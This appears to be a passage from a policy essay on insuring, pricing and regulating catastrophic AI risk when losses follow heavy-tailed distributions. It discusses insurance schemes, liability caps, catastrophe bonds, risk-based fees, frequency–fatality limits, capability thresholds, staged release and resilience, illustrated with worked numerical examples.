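The best precedent for the plan comes from medicine. Malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, so US insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began a project that analyses claims to find safer practices. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the patient death rate fell tenfold, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Insurers and doctors therefore seem to have reduced both the frequency and the severity of accidents, although other medical advances probably helped. But anaesthetic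 accidents happen to one patient at a time, so this success is only weak evidence that the plan would work for faults that affect thousands of customers at once.

Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that insurance covers 1% to 10% of cyber losses. Insurers pass about half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. The paper attributes these problems to poor cooperation, such as hoarded data and inconsistent policy wording, and argues that AI insurers can avoid the same mistakes. Cooperation would help with pricing but wouldn't make customers' losses independent.

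The total claims from one event matter more than the size of any one customer's cover. Suppose 200 companies each buy $1 billion of cover, and a fault at one model supplier reaches a quarter of them. Claims could then total $50 billion. According to the paper, private insurers can partly cover catastrophes below that amount but will offer virtually nothing for "societal-scale" ones above it. Insurers could keep total claims below $50 billion by excluding supplier failures. Cover in the billions is therefore plausible for a company's own AI mistakes, but much less so for the shared failures that could cost the most.

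The paper calls the $50 billion line a rule of thumb. It gives the 2024 CrowdStrike outage as an example of an insurable catastrophe. It puts the outage's US cost at tens of billions of dollars, far above the $1 billion to $5.4 billion that Johansmeyer found. Its examples above the line are the 2001 attacks, at about $150 billion, and Covid-19, at about $20 trillion in the United States alone.

The share of the expected loss that would exceed such a limit depends on the tail of the loss distribution. The table shows this share for three possible limits on private payments, counting only catastrophes that cost more than $1 billion and assuming that their losses follow a power law up to $10 trillion.

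| Private payments stop at | a = 0.74 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13.5 billion, as in the US nuclear scheme | 88% | 65% | 18% |
| $50 billion | 80% | 52% | 9% |
| $200 billion | 68% | 38% | 4% |

If a is 1.5, private insurers could cover nearly all of the expected loss from these events, but if a is 0.74, someone else would have to pay most of it, even if the insurers' limit were $200 billion. Proposals for insuring AI catastrophes differ on who would pay the rest.

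### Liability caps with compulsory insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying the liability and insurance rules for nuclear power to AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. Victims could sue only the developer, not its suppliers or customers. The law would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to carry insurance.

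Compulsory insurance addresses two problems that heavy tails make worse. First, a company that would go bankrupt after a $5 billion claim has little financial reason to prevent a $500 billion one. Second, the developers who expand fastest may be those who most underestimate the danger. A premium makes developers pay for part of the risk in advance, while they still have money.

The cap keeps the premium affordable, but it also leaves the largest losses out of the price. Trout argues that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers scale back rather than take more care. That may be right, but scaling back could be appropriate if the activity is dangerous enough. Trout replies that AI may greatly benefit people other than the developer, so high premiums could discourage useful work. But without a price for losses above the cap, nobody can tell whether the benefits exceed the full cost.

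The $200 billion figure also conflicts with the $50 billion threshold in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. If private insurers will cover almost nothing above $50 billion, a law can't make developers buy $200 billion of cover from them. Lawmakers would have to set the compulsory amount much lower or find another source of money.

Trout expects insurers to set prices by studying how accidents could happen, since they will have little claims data. They would probably have to offer the cover jointly, which would give them more reason to fund safety research and inspect customers. Trout accepts that insurers' ordinary methods don't produce as much care as society would want, and presents insurance as an addition to regulation.

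### A mutual owned by AI developers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also suggests a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Developers would cover one another's catastrophic losses and set safety rules for members. US nuclear operators have such a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose members must also join a separate industry body that inspects plants. That body once shared warnings that had gone unheeded at a utility, and the utility's two top executives left as a result.

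An AI mutual looks like a weak way to pool losses. It would have only a few members, and under the stable distribution with a = 0.74, the typical loss per member in a pool of five is about 1.8 times the typical loss of one member alone. Members might also share the same technical weakness, and a disaster at one could frighten investors away from all of them just when the mutual needed money.

The better argument for a mutual is that it gives each developer a financial reason to watch the others. A developer that expects to help pay for a competitor's disaster will want to see that competitor's safety tests. Members know more about the technology than any outside insurer, which helps with pricing, but they also share an interest in keeping premiums low. Losses above the mutual's limit fall on the developer that caused them, and then on victims or the state.

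### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can also pass risk to investors by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors put up the full payout in advance and earn high interest while a trust holds the money. If a specified disaster happens, investors lose some or all of their principal, and the insurer uses the lost amount to pay claims.

An investor in a catastrophe bond can't lose more than the principal, even if the loss distribution has an infinite mean, but the bond is hard to price. Suppose catastrophes above $1 billion happen once a decade, and a $1 billion bond pays out in full if one exceeds $50 billion. The expected payout is about $5.5 million a year if the tail exponent a is 0.74, and $0.28 million if it is 1.5. Well-informed buyers and sellers could therefore disagree about the expected payout by a factor of about 20.

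Some supporters of AI catastrophe bonds hope that the bonds' prices would reveal what investors collectively know about AI risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* doubts this, because AI developers know far more than investors do and someone would still have to assess the risk before issuing a bond. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, partly because locking up the full payout is expensive. AI bonds might also appeal less to investors than other catastrophe bonds do. Hurricanes rarely move the whole stock market, but an AI disaster might, because much of the market's recent growth has come from AI companies. The bonds would also cover losses only up to their principal.

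### Government cover and the problem of its price

A government can borrow and tax, so it can survive losses that would bankrupt any insurer. It would probably also help victims of a large disaster even if it hadn't promised to. A formal scheme lets the government charge developers for that help in advance.

Fees have usually been set crudely. The US government charged nuclear operators a fee equal to a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that an operator could lower this fee only by building a smaller plant, not by running it more safely.

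Trout proposes a compulsory government scheme in which developers would pay a fee, based on estimated risk, for each training run above a certain size. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely the disasters are in a regular survey. To encourage honesty, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and predicts what others will answer. Experts would earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

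Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee and making most of the respondents independent experts. These measures could make the answers honest, but the payments don't correct an error that everyone shares, because they depend on other people's answers and not on whether a disaster happens.

The fee would also depend heavily on how the agency combined the answers. Suppose nine experts put the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 1 in a million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median estimate gives an expected loss of $10 million a year, and the mean gives about $1 billion. The agency could eventually learn from claims which figure was closer if the disasters were smaller, but it couldn't expect to find out for centuries with this one.

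Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many contributors. This spending could reduce risk even if the fees were far too high or too low. It matters most for disasters that nobody could pay for afterwards, including human extinction, where Trout acknowledges that a government is no better able to pay than a company. The fee for those disasters therefore works as a tax on risk rather than as insurance.

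### Punitive damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes letting courts order a developer to pay punitive damages if its AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have become a catastrophe too large to insure. Suppose an accident did $10 million of damage but had a 1% chance of costing $100 billion. The developer might then have to pay an extra $1 billion, the expected cost of the catastrophe that didn't happen.

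The proposal recovers money while the developer can still pay, and it needs no government programme. But it doesn't compensate victims of a later catastrophe unless someone saves the money for them. It also works only if warning accidents happen first, and a fault in a shared component might not cause any.

Setting the amount would be difficult. If a jury decided that a near miss had a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe above $1 billion, the expected cost would be about $30 million with a = 1.5 and $390 million with a = 0.74, using the same $10 trillion maximum. Trout similarly objects that courts' estimates would be inconsistent and would give developers only a vague idea of what to fix. Developers might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers. Trout adds that suitable warning harms may be hard to identify, and that the proposal would stretch existing law and might violate the constitutional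 right to due process.

Some of these problems also affect Trout's survey, since experts have no better record of past catastrophes to draw on than juries do. The survey's advantage is that it sets fees before a training run, when a developer can still change its plans. Punitive damages are instead based on a real accident, which gives both sides evidence to examine.

### What nuclear and terrorism insurance show

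Optimists about pooling AI losses rely heavily on the example of nuclear power. In the US, private insurers cover about the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that US law caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The Paris Convention sets up a similar arrangement in Europe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists its layers as at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from other member states.

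Nuclear insurers also priced the risk well with very little data. By the 1970s they had estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which a later study found to be roughly right. A government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies one incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the industry's inspection body helped make serious incidents much rarer.

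This is good evidence that engineers who inspect a technology closely can estimate how often it fails, but much weaker evidence that they can estimate how severe the failures will be. Because their payments were capped, insurers needed to know how often accidents would happen but not how much the worst would cost. Chen and colleagues cite a tail exponent of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents. If that is correct, insurers have successfully covered a risk with an apparently infinite mean for decades, while the government has been responsible for losses above the cap, which make the mean infinite.

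The US government has made a small profit on the scheme so far, but that is weak evidence that its fees were high enough. If an accident large enough to reach the government's layer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, there would be a 93% chance of none between the scheme's start in 1957 and 2026, so even fees far below the expected loss would probably have made a profit.

Nuclear insurers also had time to learn, because a new reactor design takes decades to replace an old one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that AI systems go through a similar cycle in about eight months, and argues that insurers could therefore learn faster. That is plausible for common failures, but for rare ones, each new model makes insurers' records on the previous one less useful.

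After insurers withdrew terrorism cover in 2001, the US government agreed to share future losses. Insurers then returned and took on more of the risk than they otherwise would have. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes this programme as a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has encouraged people to take less care. A government can therefore restore cover quickly without knowing the right price, though taxpayers then carry a risk that nobody has measured.

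## How should capability thresholds change if extreme harms dominate?

When tails are heavy, insurance limits and liability caps leave most of the largest losses to victims or taxpayers. Preventing those losses depends mainly on the rules for when developers must add safeguards or stop. Developers base these rules on a model's capabilities, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. If extreme harms dominate, regulators should instead start by deciding how often society will accept harms of several sizes, and then derive a capability threshold from those limits. They should also limit how far one failure can spread, because making failures rarer is not enough when the tail is very heavy.

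### How to score a risk with a heavy tail

Minimising expected harm is the simplest decision rule. But if the tail exponent a is 1 or less, expected harm is either infinite or depends mostly on the maximum harm the model assumes.

A limit on exceedance probability avoids this problem. For example, a regulator might require the chance that an accident costs more than $100 million to stay below 1 in 1,000. Analysts can check this limit without knowing the shape of the tail beyond $100 million. But because the limit ignores how far costs exceed $100 million, a company could make its worst accidents ten times worse and still pass.

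Banks and insurers often measure risk by the average loss beyond a percentile, such as the average of the worst 1 in 1,000 outcomes. Under a power law with tail exponent a, this average is a/(a − 1) times the loss at the percentile, or three times at a = 1.5 and 11 times at a = 1.1. It reflects how bad the worst cases are, but like expected harm, it is infinite when a is 1 or less.

The table shows these measures for the two kinds of accident from the opening comparison and for the heavier power law from the insurance example, which has a minimum loss of $10,000.

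| | Exponential | a = 1.5 | a = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1 million | $1 million | Infinite |
| Chance of a loss above $100 million | 4 in 10^44 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 910 |
| Loss that 1 in 1,000 accidents exceeds | $6.9 million | $33 million | $113 million |
| Average of the worst 1 in 1,000 | $7.9 million | $100 million | Infinite |

### Precaution against ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose forbidding any action that could cause global, irreversible harm, such as human extinction, unless its supporters can show with near-certainty that it is safe. They would leave local or recoverable harms to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

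They argue that small chances of ruin add up. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times has a 63% chance of being ruined, and after 46,000 times the chance is 99%. They also argue that permanent destruction does harm for all future time. They treat that harm as infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it.

The first argument works only if the risk stays high enough each time. If the chance of ruin starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves with every repetition, the total risk never exceeds 1 in 5,000. The argument is therefore stronger against releasing ever more dangerous models than against a single release followed by better defences. The second argument fails if inaction could also lead to ruin. If an AI system might cause a fatal pandemic but might also prevent one, both choices carry infinite expected harm, and choosing between them still requires comparing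 the probabilities.

The verdict also depends heavily on which harms count as global. Taleb and colleagues call for severe limits on genetically modified organisms but regard the harm from nuclear power as comparatively limited. They say analysts can classify a risk by studying how its harm would spread, without calculating its probability. By that test, a customer-service chatbot is an ordinary risk, while an AI system that could copy itself across the internet might not be. A heavy tail doesn't by itself mean ruin, since society could recover from a $100 billion loss.

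### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a related conclusion using standard economics, without having to assume a heavy tail at the start. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) considers a future that depends on an unknown scale factor, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. In the simplest version of the model, if economists knew this factor, the logarithm of future consumption would follow a bell curve.

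In practice they have to estimate the factor from limited evidence. Averaging over its possible values turns the bell curve into a Student t distribution, which has a power-law tail. With ten observations and a standard neutral starting assumption, this raises the chance of a result five standard deviations below the mean from 1 in 3.5 million to 1 in 3,700.

The argument also assumes that an extra dollar matters more to poorer people. At the parameter value Weitzman uses, halving consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. As the logarithm of consumption falls, the value of an extra dollar grows exponentially, while the probability of such a fall shrinks only as a power law. Society should therefore give up an infinite amount today for one guaranteed dollar in the future, a result Weitzman calls the "dismal theorem". More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of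 data removes the infinity.

Weitzman then makes the answer finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, which depends on how much society values its own survival. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption, and a one-in-a-million chance of falling to it adds about one cent to the price of a guaranteed future dollar. If the value is 1,000 times yearly consumption, the minimum is about 0.1%, and the same chance adds about one dollar. Nobody knows which value is closer to the truth. Weitzman argues that replacing infinity with a large number doesn't help much when the number depends on an arbitrary limit.

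### Replies to the dismal theorem

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, because it requires the loss of all consumption to be infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision. Real societies accept some very small risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

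Nordhaus also argues that evidence can limit the tail. Ice-core records suggest that doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by at most about 12°C, and a firm upper bound would make the expected loss finite. Weitzman had anticipated this reply, arguing that even if physics limits the temperature, economists know so little about the damage near that limit that the possible loss of welfare is practically unbounded.

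Nordhaus studied how heavy the tail of economic disasters has been, using output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in 1.1% of the ten-year periods. The tail exponent describes how quickly larger falls become rarer. With an exponent of 3, output falling to 10% of its earlier level is eight times rarer than falling to 20%. Nordhaus estimated an exponent of 4.2 for all falls above about 15%, but only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, for falls above 70%.

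Nordhaus concludes that these tails are too thin for the theorem to apply, but they are closer to the dividing line than the paper suggests. The paper puts that line at a risk aversion of 4 for an exponent of 3, but the estimated exponents describe cumulative probabilities, for which the line is at 3. Weitzman's assumed risk aversion of 2 is therefore only slightly below the line for the worst falls. The countries in the data could also trade with a world that was still functioning, which might not be possible after a global disaster.

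Perhaps the most useful reply for regulators is that the theorem leaves out policies. If no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes don't affect which policy is best, however bad they are. Nordhaus suggests a test, which he illustrates with earthquakes. Planners might first consider only earthquakes that happen at least once a century, and decide to ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They then repeat the analysis with rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the size of the banned zone soon settles, they can stop, but if it keeps growing, the tail dominates the decision.

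Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. Despite their dispute, Nordhaus agrees with him that tail events can be extremely important, and lists "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that justify paying attention to them.

### Limits for dams and chemical plants

Safety regulators faced a version of this problem long before AI. Limiting the risk to each person is not enough, because small individual risks can add up to many deaths. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a death through technical failure. On average, a thousand such cars cause one death a century, and ten million cause 100 deaths a year.

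Some regulators therefore also use a frequency–fatality curve, which plots how often accidents kill at least n people. They compare it with a limit of the form

accidents per year with n or more deaths ≤ C / n^b

C sets the overall strictness, and b sets how quickly the limit falls as deaths increase. If b = 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If b = 2, they must be 100 times rarer, which reflects a stronger aversion to many deaths at once.

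Countries have chosen very different limits. The Dutch limit for chemical plants has C = 0.001 and b = 2, so it allows an accident with 50 or more deaths once in 2.5 million years. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) suggested once in 5,000 years, which is 500 times as often. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* explains that this figure came from industrial sites on Canvey Island in the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not suit very different risks, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. Copying either number directly into AI rules would therefore be a mistake.

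US dam regulators use such limits as guidance. In its *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016), FERC tells engineers not to base a decision only on where a dam falls on the chart. Even when risk is below the limit, owners must keep reducing it until further reductions are impracticable or not cost-effective. FERC also holds that society, not the dam's owner, decides which risks are tolerable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent, and that this has let developers present speculative safety claims as if they met established standards.

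These limits also have a logical flaw, which Evans and Høj (2023) illustrate in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. One system kills ten people once in ten years, and another kills 100 people once a century. Each exactly meets a limit of 1/n. If a regulator assesses them together and doubles the limit to allow for two systems, the pair reaches only 55% of the new limit. A company could therefore make its products look safer by combining them in one application. Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise the average harm from accidents, counting large accidents more heavily if society wishes. If the mean is infinite, however, their alternative has the problems that the limit was meant to avoid.

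### An AI harm curve that is over the limit

Suppose a regulator allows AI to cause an event with 50 or more deaths at most once in 1,000 years. The table shows a harm curve that just meets this limit and two ways to extend the limit to larger events. The curve's exponent, a = 0.74, is again only an illustration.

| Deaths, at least | Harm curve: once in | Limit if b = 1: once in | Limit if b = 2: once in |
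|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 500 | 5,500 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 5,000 | 30,000 years | 100,000 years | 10 million years |
| 500,000 | 910,000 years | 10 million years | 100 billion years |

At 5,000 deaths, the curve is about 3 times the limit if b = 1 and about 330 times the limit if b = 2.

Making every event rarer doesn't fully solve the problem. If safeguards cut all frequencies tenfold, the harm curve still crosses the b = 1 limit at about 350,000 deaths. A power law stays below the limit at every size only if a is at least as large as b, or if something caps the size of events. With b = 2, even a curve with a = 1.5 exceeds the limit at large enough sizes.

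### From a limit on deaths to a capability threshold

US nuclear regulators use limits on risk to choose safety measures. Koessler and colleagues cite this as a precedent for deriving AI capability thresholds from risk limits. The chance that an attacker succeeds with a model's help could link the model's capabilities to the level of risk.

For example, assume that people make ten serious attempts a year at an attack that would kill at least 50 people, and that deaths from successful attacks follow a power law. The table shows the highest chance of success per attempt that would keep these attacks within the limits.

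| Limits that apply | a = 0.74 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths only | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50 and 5,000 deaths, b = 1 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50 and 5,000 deaths, b = 2 | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 100,000 |

A developer would need safeguards for any model that could raise the chance of success above the relevant threshold. The heavier tail and society's aversion to large disasters both lower that threshold. At a = 0.74, changing b from 1 to 2 lowers it by a factor of 100.

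No test of a model can measure a 1 in 3.3 million chance of a successful attack. Under the strictest rule, developers would in practice need strong safeguards for any model that gave attackers meaningful help, or good evidence that other barriers would stop those attackers. This is one reason Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions rather than determine them automatically.

### Setting limits at several severities

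First, regulators would set maximum frequencies for events of different sizes, such as 50, 5,000 and 500,000 deaths. Developers would then need a risk estimate for each size. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests starting with a few scenarios, since modelling every possible one is extremely difficult. It also recommends making thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict.

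The main drawbacks are that the estimates can look more precise than they are and that developers may be tempted to choose convenient ones. Regulators could reduce the temptation by having someone other than the developer choose the tail exponent, and by requiring results for several plausible values.

None of the frameworks and laws discussed earlier sets such a maximum. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 7% for how it sets its risk tolerance, and recommended that the company state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and severity.

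### Leaving a margin below a suspected jump

If harm might jump at some level of ability, safeguards have to be ready before a model reaches it. How far below that level work on safeguards should begin depends on how fast models improve, how often developers test them and how long safeguards take to build. If the length of the tasks AI agents can complete keeps doubling about every four months, as estimated earlier, that length could grow almost fivefold in the nine months a developer might need to run the next test and install safeguards. So if a dangerous task takes a skilled person 40 hours, the developer should start work on safeguards when models can complete tasks of about eight hours.

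This calculation assumes that developers know roughly where the jump will happen and that ability grows steadily up to that point. The sudden success of OpenAI's newest models on AISI's simulated company network is a reason not to rely on either assumption. A wide margin will also lead developers to restrict some models that would have caused no serious harm.

A fixed margin could help competitors cooperate even if its exact size is somewhat arbitrary. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When players don't know how much is needed to prevent it, contributions collapse, even among those who would prefer to cooperate. Anthropic's policy no longer has a fixed buffer, while OpenAI still adds a margin when its tests are inconclusive.

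### Limiting how many systems one fault can reach

Capping the number of customers each fault can affect matters most when tails are very heavy. Suppose each fault in an AI service affects at least 1,000 customers, the number affected follows a power law with tail exponent a, and the largest faults affect ten million. Lowering the maximum to 100,000 reduces the average number affected by 75% if a = 0.74, but by only 6% if a = 1.5. With the heavier tail, the cap reduces the expected number of customers affected as much as preventing three-quarters of all faults would.

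Developers could impose such a cap by updating customers in groups, or by keeping some customers on an older version that doesn't share the fault. Someone must then detect the fault and stop it before it reaches the next group. Regulators would also need to know which essential services depend on the same model, including those that buy it through another company. Taleb and colleagues similarly argue that barriers in nature often stop local damage from spreading across the world.

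However, updating customers in groups would also delay urgent repairs. If attackers already know about a weakness, the later groups remain exposed, so a sensible rule would allow faster security updates. Maintaining several versions also costs money and may leave some customers with a worse model. None of the frameworks and laws discussed earlier appears to set a numerical cap, although the EU Code of Practice asks developers to consider cascading effects.

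### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and expands access only if results are acceptable. The table assumes that each use has the same independent chance of failure.

| Failure rate per use | Chance of seeing a failure in 10,000 uses | Chance of seeing a failure in 1 million uses | Expected failures in 1 billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain | 1 million |
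| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | Almost certain | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1 |

A trial with a million uses is good for finding common failures but will usually miss one that happens once in ten million uses. Some failures can't appear in a small trial at all. For example, a fault can't disable half the country's hospitals at once while only three use the system. Criminals may also have little reason to attack a product until many people depend on it.

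Releasing a model in stages still reduces harm, because an early failure affects fewer people. Developers need good monitoring and a stopping rule set before the trial, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away bad results. For example, a developer willing to accept one moderate failure per million uses might stop if it sees three or more in the first million. This rule would stop a model that fails at the acceptable rate 8% of the time, and one that fails at five times that rate 88% of the time. For very severe failures, it makes more sense to stop after the first one or after a serious near miss.

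Each stage delays the benefits for everyone still waiting and may give competitors an advantage. Mengesha says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already monitor models after release, and recommends adding measures of a model's effects on society to the capability triggers in their policies.

### Giving no credit for a short quiet period

By the rule of three, showing that events with 50 deaths happen less than once in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years without one. Thirty models in use at once would provide that much experience in a century, but only if they stayed the same and failed independently. A regulator therefore shouldn't relax a limit on catastrophic harm just because two or three years have passed without a catastrophe. The financial system seemed stable for two decades before the crash of 2008, and Taleb and colleagues argue that this calm hid how closely firms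 had come to depend on one another.

This rule is hard on developers whose models really are safe, since good results alone can't earn these developers more freedom. They would need other evidence, such as tests of each safeguard or proof that the model can't reach critical systems. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks already accept part of this principle. A period without incidents can still be good evidence about common failures, so regulators could relax the rules for those failures sooner.

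### Could a tiny probability justify any restriction?

Critics can object that someone can always imagine a worse disaster and use it to justify almost any rule. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) acknowledges that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite, and concludes that developers need rigorous assessments for each context. HSE warns that strict protection for everyone can lead regulators to plan for worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality, but it also believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely.

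Frequency limits partly prevent tiny probabilities of infinite loss from dominating decisions, because they never multiply the two. An event that analysts expect once in a trillion years would fall within every limit in the harm-curve table. To block a model under these limits, someone has to describe how the disaster would happen and defend an estimate of how often. People can still invent a high estimate, so independent reviewers should examine the estimates and apply the same standard to the risks of not releasing the model.

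Analysts can also apply Nordhaus's earthquake test by checking whether the best safeguard changes when they consider 1-in-a-million events as well as 1-in-1,000 ones. If it doesn't, they don't need to agree about the far tail. If the recommended restrictions keep getting tighter as the scenarios become more remote, the decision rests on speculation, and officials should say so.

### The cost of delay

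Restrictions can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Consider a medical AI model that would save 1,000 lives a year but could also cause an event with 50 or more deaths once in 1,000 years. With a = 1.5, the expected number of deaths is about 0.15 a year. With a = 0.74 and no limit on deaths except the world's population, it is about 26. Both figures are far below the number of lives saved, so a six-month delay would be hard to justify by expected deaths alone.

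If such events happen once a decade, however, the expected toll is about 15 deaths a year with the thinner tail and 2,600 with the heavier one, so the tail exponent determines whether the model does more good than harm. Counting deaths this way may understate the worst outcomes. Taleb and colleagues argue that destroying everything is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because no one is left to recover.

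Delay is most valuable when people use the time to repair weaknesses or build safeguards, and when the possible harm is irreversible. If nothing improves in the meantime, delay only postpones both the risk and the benefits. Restrictions can also create risks, for example by keeping a good defensive tool from hospitals that are already under attack. FERC recognises a similar problem with dams, where construction to fix one weakness can temporarily make another failure more likely. A developer could avoid some of these drawbacks by giving early access to medical researchers and security teams while withholding the model from everyone else.

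### Is resilience a better investment than prediction?

If nobody can estimate the tail, preparing society to withstand failures may be better than trying to predict which model will cause one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that society has neglected resilience more than any other defence against AI risks. A hospital with paper records and trained staff can keep working through an outage whether the cause is a cyberattack, a faulty update or an AI agent.

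Mengesha agrees that AI safety policies focus too much on prevention. If safeguards stop 99% of 100 serious attacks a year, about one a year still gets through. Mengesha proposes a public register in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would state in advance what they would do in various emergencies. Reviewers could then find gaps and conflicting plans before a crisis. Companies have little reason to pay for such preparation, since most of the benefit goes to others.

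When tails are heavy, measures that stop a failure from spreading reduce the frequency of extreme losses more than measures that reduce every loss by the same share. If better preparation halved every loss, expected harm would also halve, but losses above any given size would become only 40% less frequent at a tail exponent of a = 0.74, compared with 65% at a = 1.5. A faster response can stop a failure from spreading. In the earlier example of malicious software, halving the time defenders needed doubled the tail exponent.

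Resilience can't replace thresholds for harms that leave no chance to recover, and Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most for existential risk. For other harms, good preparation could justify looser thresholds. In the example with ten attempted attacks a year, suppose better emergency response raised the tail exponent for deaths from 0.74 to 1.5. With b = 1, the highest acceptable chance of success per attempt would rise from 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 10,000. Regulators should wait for evidence from drills and real emergencies before loosening thresholds, because a written emergency plan alone doesn't change the tail.
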